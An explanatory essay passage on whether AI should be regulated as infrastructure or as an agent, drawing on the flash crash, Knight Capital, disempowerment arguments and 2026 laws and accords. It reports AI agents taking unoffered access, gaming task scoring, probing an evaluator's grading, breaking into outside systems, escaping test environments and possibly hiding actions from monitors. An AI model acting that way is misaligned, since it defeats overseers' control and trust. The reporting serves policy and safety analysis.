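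Governments prevent many bank runs by guaranteeing deposits, so depositors have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. OpenAI might similarly have prevented this attack by telling the agents how it would score them. Agents with impossible tasks could then have submitted the flags they had calculated, but OpenAI would have recorded unearned successes.

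## Can control pass to AI systems without any of them seeking it?

OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had offered them, but people also hand control to software on purpose. The box-buying firm gave its agent a payment account to save the clerk time. People can delegate control over money, live software, physical equipment or decisions inside an organisation. In each case, it matters who can still stop the system and how fast they can do it.

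Delegating work to AI systems is far from permanently losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of risks to civilisation, counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic way to get it back. A firm that can close its AI agent's account tomorrow is far from that point.

### Money and the flash crash of 2010

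Trading firms let software spend money long before chatbots had payment accounts. On 6 May 2010 a large investor used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow an index of large American companies, as protection against falling share prices. The algorithm sold about 35,000 of them for roughly $1.9 billion between 2.32 and 2.45 in the afternoon, according to the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

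The algorithm and other investors together sold a net total of more than 80,000 contracts, while investors on the other side bought only about 50,000. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the selling was 13 times, and the buying 10 times, what it had been at that hour on the previous three days.

On May 6, 2010, the main US share indexes were already down more than 4 percent when they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, co-written by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points and closed down 348.

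A rule built into the exchange's software stopped the fall in the E-Mini. At 28 seconds past 2.45, it paused trading in the contract for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed. The investor's algorithm kept selling as the market rose, until 2.51.

When an AI agent pays from an account, the bank can play the role the exchange played here by capping the agent's spending or freezing the account. But a payment below the cap goes through unless someone is checking. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could slowly lose influence to AI, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) propose tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision. They judged in early 2025 that people had delegated only a small share of economic choices to AI, in areas such as trading,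 logistics and product recommendations.

### Live software and Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software fault nearly bankrupted Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading. The fault was in its router, the program it used to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to 2003, when the firm stopped using one of the router's functions but left the code in place. In 2005 the firm moved the counter that stopped this function once an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old function. When orders with that switch reached the eighth server, the old function started and kept trading,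 because it no longer received a count of the shares it had already bought or sold.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight Capital was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had unintentionally sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight Capital's staff had the authority to disconnect the router at any time. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they didn't usually read messages of that type. Senior staff saw the holdings pile up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the firm hadn't connected the limit to any system that could block orders. It also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. While the router kept trading, engineers tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven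 servers that were working correctly, which spread the fault to them.

An off switch was therefore of little use to people who didn't understand what the software was doing. The same problem could arise when AI agents have permission to change live systems. An engineer can usually reverse a bad change, but first has to find it. If an agent makes 200 changes a day and one of them causes trouble a month later, the engineer has about 6,000 changes to search through.

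### Equipment and organisations

Mistakes with physical equipment are harder to undo than mistaken trades. After the flash crash, CME Group called for common rules on cancelling trades that were clearly errors, but a collision can't be undone. A pause also works less well on a road than in a market. A car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour covers 150 metres in five seconds, so a passenger who needs that long to notice a mistake and brake will often be too late. Power grids rely on circuit breakers because they can cut off a faulty line before an operator has read the alarm.

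Weapons can leave even less room for correction. If a drone flies without a data link, as those in Libya could, its operators can't call it back. Keeping a person in charge of the trigger may not help much, because a soldier with ten seconds to decide and no other information about the target has little basis for refusing to fire. Still, the soldier can refuse, so the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick goes too far in *Domination* when he sees no difference in agency between a robot that fires a rifle and an AI system that picks targets for a person to shoot.

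Inside organisations, software can shape a decision that a person formally makes. Suppose a firm receives 400 job applications, an AI model ranks them, and a manager reads the top 20. The manager can quickly overrule the model on any of those 20, but the other 380 applicants lose their chance without anyone reading their applications. Some of them could go to court. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026) draws on cases in which people challenged AI decisions, and argues that courts can apply due process and equal protection to such decisions. But a court can act only after someone learns that software affected the decision and brings a case.

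| What the system controls | Example | Who can stop or overrule it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Selling algorithm, 2010 | The exchange | An automatic pause, within minutes of the sharp fall |
| Money | AI agent with a payment account | The bank or the account's owner | At once above a cap, otherwise when someone checks |
| Live software | Knight Capital's router, 2012 | The firm's staff | About 45 minutes |
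| Equipment | Drone without a data link | Its operators | Only before launch |
| Organisations | Software that ranks applicants | A manager or a court | Minutes for applications the manager reads, otherwise months or years |

### Harm without intentions

Neither of the two trading programs was an agent by the causal test. The selling algorithm kept selling after the market had turned, and the router kept sending orders after it had filled the ones it was given. For 45 minutes, Knight Capital's staff couldn't get the router to do what they wanted, so a system with no aims can still escape its owner's control in practice. This counts against the view that the firms held all the power and just used the programs badly.

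Agency could have made either case better or worse. An agent trying to fill 212 orders would have stopped once it could see they were filled. An agent determined to sell 75,000 contracts might have responded to the exchange's pause by selling something similar on another exchange.

Butterick thinks AI as a whole can cause harm without having aims. He expects its disasters to be "consequential but not agentic", just as a tornado destroys houses without feeling anything about them. So he is not reassured by the claim that AI systems have no desires and don't want to take over. His later essay *Extinction-level capitalism* compares such effects to the Grand Canyon, which a river carved without any plan.

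Butterick also uses an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner in which a technology, unlike a river, redistributed power between people. A mechanical tomato harvester developed in California in the 1950s worked very well but cost too much for small growers. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared. The machine had no agency and did exactly what its makers intended. Butterick represents plaintiffs in several cases against AI companies, so he isn't neutral, but the example doesn't depend on his view of those companies.

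The same point applies to markets and bureaucracies. In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi call them "regularly indifferent, and sometimes inimical" to the people in them. Higher bread prices can leave a family hungry even if every baker and miller wishes that family well.

Comparing AI to money or markets therefore doesn't show that AI is safe. At most, the comparison rules out one kind of danger, that an AI system will work around the people trying to stop it. Someone who accepts the comparison still has to ask what keeps markets and governments useful to people, and whether AI could weaken that.

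### What happens if institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues answer that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they can't function without them. Their argument doesn't require any AI system to seek power, or even to disobey. It runs as follows:

1. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them just by being needed as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
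2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more of these roles. Firms and governments that refuse to use it fall behind those that do.
3. As the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. AI systems also pursue whatever the systems already reward, including things that are bad for people, more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that gains wealth by replacing workers can spend some of it on lobbying against limits on replacing workers.
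6. Eventually people may be unable to command resources or affect what happens to them.

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. Shops sell coffee because people want it and have money to buy it, and most people have that money because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work, the money would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it.

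People might get little warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Even without a collapse, people could lose influence while living well on dividends or state payments, as AI systems made a growing share of the decisions about what to build.

Governments depend on people in similar ways. Butterick notes that in 2023 the US government got 48 percent of its revenue from income taxes and 36 percent from payroll taxes, so high unemployment would greatly reduce its revenue. A government that taxed AI companies instead would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated or healthy enough to work. It would also need fewer people to enforce its orders if AI systems could do that work. Today police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that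 demands too much of them risks a coup.

Harmful ideas have been limited by their own effects, because a community that adopted a sufficiently destructive one tended to fail, and the idea disappeared with it. If AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas among themselves, an idea could survive without benefiting its human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why an obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay every citizen an income, could backfire. Citizens would then depend on the government for money when it no longer depended on them for taxes. The researchers conclude that making each AI system do what its developer wants would not be enough to prevent the problem.

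The closest existing evidence comes from countries that live on oil revenue, and it is mixed. Gulf monarchies provide generous benefits, charge little tax and give citizens hardly any say in government. But Venezuela was both a major oil producer and a stable democracy from 1958 until the 1990s, and Norway, which found oil in the 1960s, is still a strong democracy. Butterick adds that wealth has made even Norway's government less disciplined with money. These cases suggest that needing taxpayers helps keep a government responsive, but that established institutions can have much the same effect. None of them shows what would happen if a government also stopped needing soldiers and clerks.

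### Power for AI systems or for their owners

Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes a similar loss of influence in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), but he sees the urgent problem as conflict among people rather than between people and AI. If the best AI systems remain expensive to build, a few companies could control much of the thinking that the world economy depends on. They could then pressure a whole country by cutting off its access, which he likens to a national strike.

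He agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that mutual dependence has protected ordinary people. Once machines could supply labour, innovation and military strength, a rich elite would have less reason to pay for public schools or a basic income. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and it assumes AI that matches human ability in general. His first remedy is competition policy. A few companies would also be much less likely to dominate if rivals could cheaply copy the leading models.

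Kulveit and colleagues think that the elite could lose control too. An owner who can't follow what thousands of AI systems are doing may approve their proposals without understanding them. Whether the owner or the software made the decision may make little difference to a worker who has lost their job and bargaining power, but it matters a great deal for finding a remedy. A court order to sell the company won't help if the new owner understands the systems no better.

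### Do ownership, law and politics keep people in charge?

One reply to these arguments is that AI systems would still belong to someone. Most shareholders have little idea what their companies do from day to day, but they receive the profits and can vote to replace the directors. Their legal position would be the same if AI ran the companies. This is a good reason to doubt that owners would quickly become poor. It is less reassuring for people who own no shares and live on their wages. Legal ownership also doesn't guarantee control, since Knight Capital's ownership of its router didn't help the company stop it.

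Competition and law can also correct systems that go wrong. Knight Capital came close to bankruptcy and merged with another trading company within a year. It also paid a $12 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Within two weeks of the flash crash, the SEC began working with exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares. In June 2010 it approved a rule that halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 percent in the previous five, as CNNMoney (2010) reports.

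But when Knight Capital suffered its loss, an SEC rule adopted in November 2010 already required brokers to have controls against mistaken orders, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally traded on test data. It fixed that fault but didn't check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Competition can reward a firm for removing human checks that slow it down, which is why Kulveit and colleagues count it among the causes of control passing to AI systems. Competition also punishes a firm for losing its own money. This gives the firm a reason to supervise an AI agent more closely if the agent wastes money, but not if it saves money by treating suppliers badly.

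Voters could step in where competition fails. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers the objection that its proposals could speed up human disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could support those who lose their jobs. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democracies to keep such power in check, because they were set up to protect private property from voters. That claim is too sweeping, since democracies have taxed, regulated and broken up large companies. But the right to vote offers weaker protection if elected officials depend on AI systems to tell them what a law does.

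In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of human control but leave out feedback that would slow it. He says they portray a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

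This is a fair criticism of the argument as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protests and regulation, but mostly to explain why AI would make them less effective. But Jedlička doesn't conclude that things will turn out well. He expects that people's reactions to what they believe is coming could cause major social conflict before AI reaches the abilities they fear.

History also gives some evidence that people can bring powerful institutions under control. Carvalho notes that industrialisation led to upheaval and the threat of revolution, and that advanced economies responded with unemployment insurance, pensions, and public education and healthcare. People changed the rules for factories and markets, which had no intentions either.

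Butterick points out that the workers who won earlier labour reforms had power over industry because it needed their labour, and over governments because they could vote. Even so, the reforms took decades, and some of the conflicts were violent. A strike costs a factory owner money only if the factory can't run without the strikers. If AI removed that leverage, the history of labour reform would be a poor guide to what people could achieve afterwards. Butterick thinks AI companies currently need the public more than the public needs them, which would make limits easier to impose now than after machines had taken over most of the work.

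## How should AI be regulated if it is infrastructure, and how if it is an agent?

Electricity rules mostly cover equipment and the people who install it, while banking rules cover institutions that many others depend on. If AI systems are agents, regulators also have to consider what a system can access and what it might do, even before anyone sells it.

### Rules from electricity, banking and aviation

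Electricity regulation combines product standards, liability and utility regulation. Standards specify how to make and install equipment safely. If a faulty heater or bad wiring burns down a house, liability law lets the owner sue the manufacturer or the electrician. Utility regulation typically limits the prices of companies with little competition and requires them to serve every customer.

Under these rules, the developer of the box-buying agent would have to meet a standard for software that makes payments, and the firm would be responsible for careless use. If nearly every firm depended on one developer, a regulator could stop that developer from cutting off customers without good reason. But nobody can test a general-purpose model for every use the way an inspector can test a wire for the current it will carry. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn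 against making developers responsible for risks that depend on how each customer uses a model.

Bank supervisors examine banks' accounts before trouble starts, and disclosure rules let investors see banks' risks. Deposit insurance and emergency loans from the central bank limit the damage if a bank does get into trouble. Supervisors could similarly examine AI developers' safety controls, and governments could arrange a backup model for hospitals in case their usual one failed. A public fund could also compensate people harmed by AI. Deposit insurance encourages banks to take more risk because insured depositors stop worrying about it, so governments combine the insurance with supervision. An AI compensation fund would also need to be combined with supervision of developers.

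Regulators who expect a system to look for ways around a rule need other measures. They can limit its access, for example by having the bank enforce a buying agent's spending cap. They can require agents to identify themselves, so that a supplier knows which firm is responsible for an order. They can also require tests before release, and keep the power to halt training if a model becomes dangerous earlier. Lawfare suggests aviation as a model, because the US regulator approves a new aeroplane before it flies and other rules cover pilots, maintenance and landing. But an AI system, unlike an aeroplane, may behave differently when it is being inspected. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tried to find out how METR would mark its work.

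### Did regulators wait to act on electricity?

Brian Williamson, a technology policy consultant, argues in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis that regulators "didn't rush" with steam or electricity, but waited until the dangers of particular applications became visible. He thinks governments should do the same with AI. For instance, if AI makes mass surveillance cheap, he thinks the answer may be a surveillance law that applies whether or not the surveillance uses AI.

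The early history of electrical safety supports only part of this. On 19 October 1881, almost a year before Edison opened his power station in New York, the city's fire insurers adopted a standard for electric lighting, which Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999) reproduces in full. Wires needed two coats of insulation and 50 percent more conductivity than the calculated requirement. Each building supplied from outside needed a shut-off where the current entered, and the insurers banned open arc lights. Anyone who wanted electric light had to apply for permission and send in at least three feet of the wire.

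The insurers had visible dangers to respond to. Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting* says one group of insurers reported electrical fires in 23 of 65 mills. At the 1893 Chicago world's fair, the jute front of an electrical display often caught fire. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* recounts that William Henry Merrill, who inspected the fair's electrical installations, founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894. The organization developed safety standards and tests for electrical equipment.

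In March 1896, insurers met engineers and representatives of the telegraph and street-railway industries in New York to agree on a single national electrical code. They also wanted to enforce it, according to the record of the meeting, the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules' *Joint Conference of Electrical, Insurance and Allied Interests*. The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* followed in 1897, when very few American homes had electric light.

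Williamson is right that government didn't lead. The code had no legal force of its own, though cities across the country later adopted it. The US Bureau of Standards, whose account NIST publishes, later wrote a separate electrical safety code to accompany it. But detailed rules existed almost from the start, and they covered the wiring for every use of electricity, "light, heat and power". Those rules were closer to setting standards for AI models than to regulating only their applications.

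The insurers also had a strong reason to act early because they paid for fire damage. Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers face heavy pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause. If so, private rules for AI may not appear as quickly as they did for wiring unless liability or insurance makes someone pay for the damage.

Williamson also warns that competitors exaggerate dangers. In the late 1880s, Edison and George Westinghouse staged demonstrations to sway opinion on whether direct or alternating current was safer. An AI company can likewise have commercial reasons to call a rival's open model a threat.

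Chatham House, a London policy institute, criticised the electricity comparison in 2023 for its effect on governments. It argued that officials who assume AI will be as essential as electricity will see almost any limit on its use as an obstacle to progress. Several national strategies aimed to spread AI throughout the economy rather than find out where it worked, and one proposed requiring AI in other publicly funded investments. Poorer countries might spend too much on AI and too little on sanitation or clean energy. Some of the institute's examples of what AI couldn't do are now out of date, but its point about budgets doesn't depend on them, because better AI does little for a hospital that needs clean water.

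### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, but they still want governments to act. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. Examples include early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better network defences. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which limits who can get powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

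"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation would do harm if its premise is right. It would leave fewer developers in the market, so more businesses would depend on the same models and share their flaws. Shared flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread from computer to computer in the 2000s. Fewer independent researchers would have the access they need to study safety. A society that relied on keeping AI scarce would also be badly prepared if someone leaked a model or found a cheaper way to train one.

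The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear controls worked partly because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. It estimates that publicly available models trail the leading ones by a few months at most, so keeping the technology scarce would take ever stricter controls.

The same essay sets a higher bar for measures that act on harms that haven't happened yet, restrict people who aren't responsible for those harms, or bypass the normal process of making law. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. As an example of resilience, they cite automated tools that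 find software flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools were available to attackers too, but defenders used them to repair their systems.

The journalist Derek Thompson, whom the essay answers, accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy but not their view of safety. He thinks AI is unlike earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect, and that this can justify stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption by organisations offers little protection against misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for it.

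Others object to waiting for clearer evidence. *Radical Optionality* accepts that experts disagree deeply about what AI will become, but says that delay is also risky. It argues that if AI could bring changes as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, governments should start building the capacity to oversee it now. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that a slow start doesn't make a technology normal. It still says Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because defences have to keep up with attackers who also use AI.

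The law professor Paul Ohm, writing in Jotwell, puts the burden of proof on people who say AI is unlike any earlier technology. But he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience, and he would do more about the power of the few investors who profit from AI.

The incidents of July 2026 give each side some support. Hugging Face detected the intruding agents and cut them off by itself, the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But resilience depends on someone noticing an intrusion, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached after its own models broke into their systems hadn't noticed anything.

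Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their recommendations conflict with those for controlling a superintelligence. Releasing open models spreads power among more people if AI is a tool, but could make a power-seeking system impossible to contain. They therefore doubt that a compromise between the two approaches would work, but hope both sides can agree on measures such as transparency and incident reporting.

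### When stricter rules become the better bet

A simple calculation shows how likely the danger has to be before strict rules do more good than harm. The losses below are invented and have no particular unit.

| | AI doesn't seek power | AI seeks power |
|---|---|---|
| Light policy | 0 | 100 |
| Strict policy | 10 | 40 |

If AI doesn't seek power, strict rules cost 10 in lost uses and weaker competition. If it does, they reduce the loss from 100 to 40. Let *p* be the probability that AI seeks power. The average loss is

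- with a light policy: 100*p*
- with a strict policy: 10(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 10 + 30*p*

The two are equal when 70*p* = 10, so *p* is 1/7, or about 14 percent. Above that, the strict policy is better. In general, the threshold is

*p* = cost of unneeded strictness / (that cost + loss avoided when strictness is needed)

The result depends heavily on the second column. If the losses there were ten times as large, 1,000 and 400, the threshold would fall to 10/610, or about 1.6 percent. If open models soon undid most of the strict policy's effect, so that it reduced the loss only from 100 to 90, the threshold would rise to 50 percent. If restriction made matters worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear, a light policy would be better whatever the probability. So two people who agree on the danger can disagree about policy because they expect the rules to have different effects.

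Suppose resilience is a third choice, with a loss of 2 if AI doesn't seek power and 70 if it does. It is then the best choice if the probability that AI seeks power is between about 6 and 21 percent. A light policy is better below that range, and a strict one is better above it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations as a guide to policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but nobody has comparable records for AI takeovers, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The threshold avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require an agreed probability, but the losses are just as hard to estimate. The table also assumes that a government chooses only once, when it can start with rules that are easy to reverse and tighten them as evidence arrives. That is a reason to favour measures that produce evidence.

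### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act mostly treats AI as a product. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a term also used in banking supervision.

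The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the law's first test.

A law about products is hard to apply to these incidents because they happened while the companies were testing their models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts testing before a model reaches the market, except in real-world conditions, and that experts doubt the Act covers these cases. A Commission official told reporters that the Act would not apply during tests, but would if a model got out and affected the European market, as happened at Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione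 europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this reading will lead to legal disputes. The official's view brings the Act closer to rules for agents, because a model could come under the law through its own actions rather than a company's decision to sell it. When the requests became public, the Commission had found no breach.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty to report serious incidents has important limits, and that regulators should interpret it broadly so that companies can't leave similar cases unreported.

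The newest rule is much closer to what Williamson recommends, since it concerns a specific use. From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Applying this ban doesn't require deciding whether AI is an agent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million, or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

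### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois borrowed more from financial regulation. Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires an annual independent audit of each covered developer's safety practices, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the bill as modelled on laws in California and New York.

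CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that the catastrophic risks covered by the law include an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. That threshold could apply whether a criminal misused a model or the model acted against its developer's wishes, so applying it doesn't require deciding which is more likely. Transparency and auditing are also among the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor say both sides accept.

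The White House accord of 29 September 2026 describes AI in much more agent-like terms, but it is voluntary. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the six companies that signed it promised controls during training and use to prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. These controls address actions a model might take itself, a risk that electricity does not pose. An internal team is supposed to check the controls, an outside auditor to check the team's work, and a committee of each company's board to review the results.

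However, the accord relies on the companies for enforcement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding". Robles' *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

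CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed with the White House to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. A federal task force is also considering how existing liability law applies to AI companies, an approach closer to the electricity model.

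Congress may go further with the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the first version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of the bill's sponsors proposed in November that stronger state laws remain in force.

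At a debate in early December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia suggested that Washington handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety. He objected to a proposal to block state rules for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

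### The companies' own pauses

The clearest cases of treating AI as an agent came from the companies that build it. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

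OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. An electricity company would also shut down a faulty plant, but OpenAI then looked for flaws that an AI could use to escape. It had teams of AI agents try to escape, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that they found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

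These pauses suggest that a brief stop hurts a company less than a long ban would, but they are weak evidence that companies will always stop when they should. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to restart, while its competitors could continue. Outside reviewers have provided some check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its product safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.
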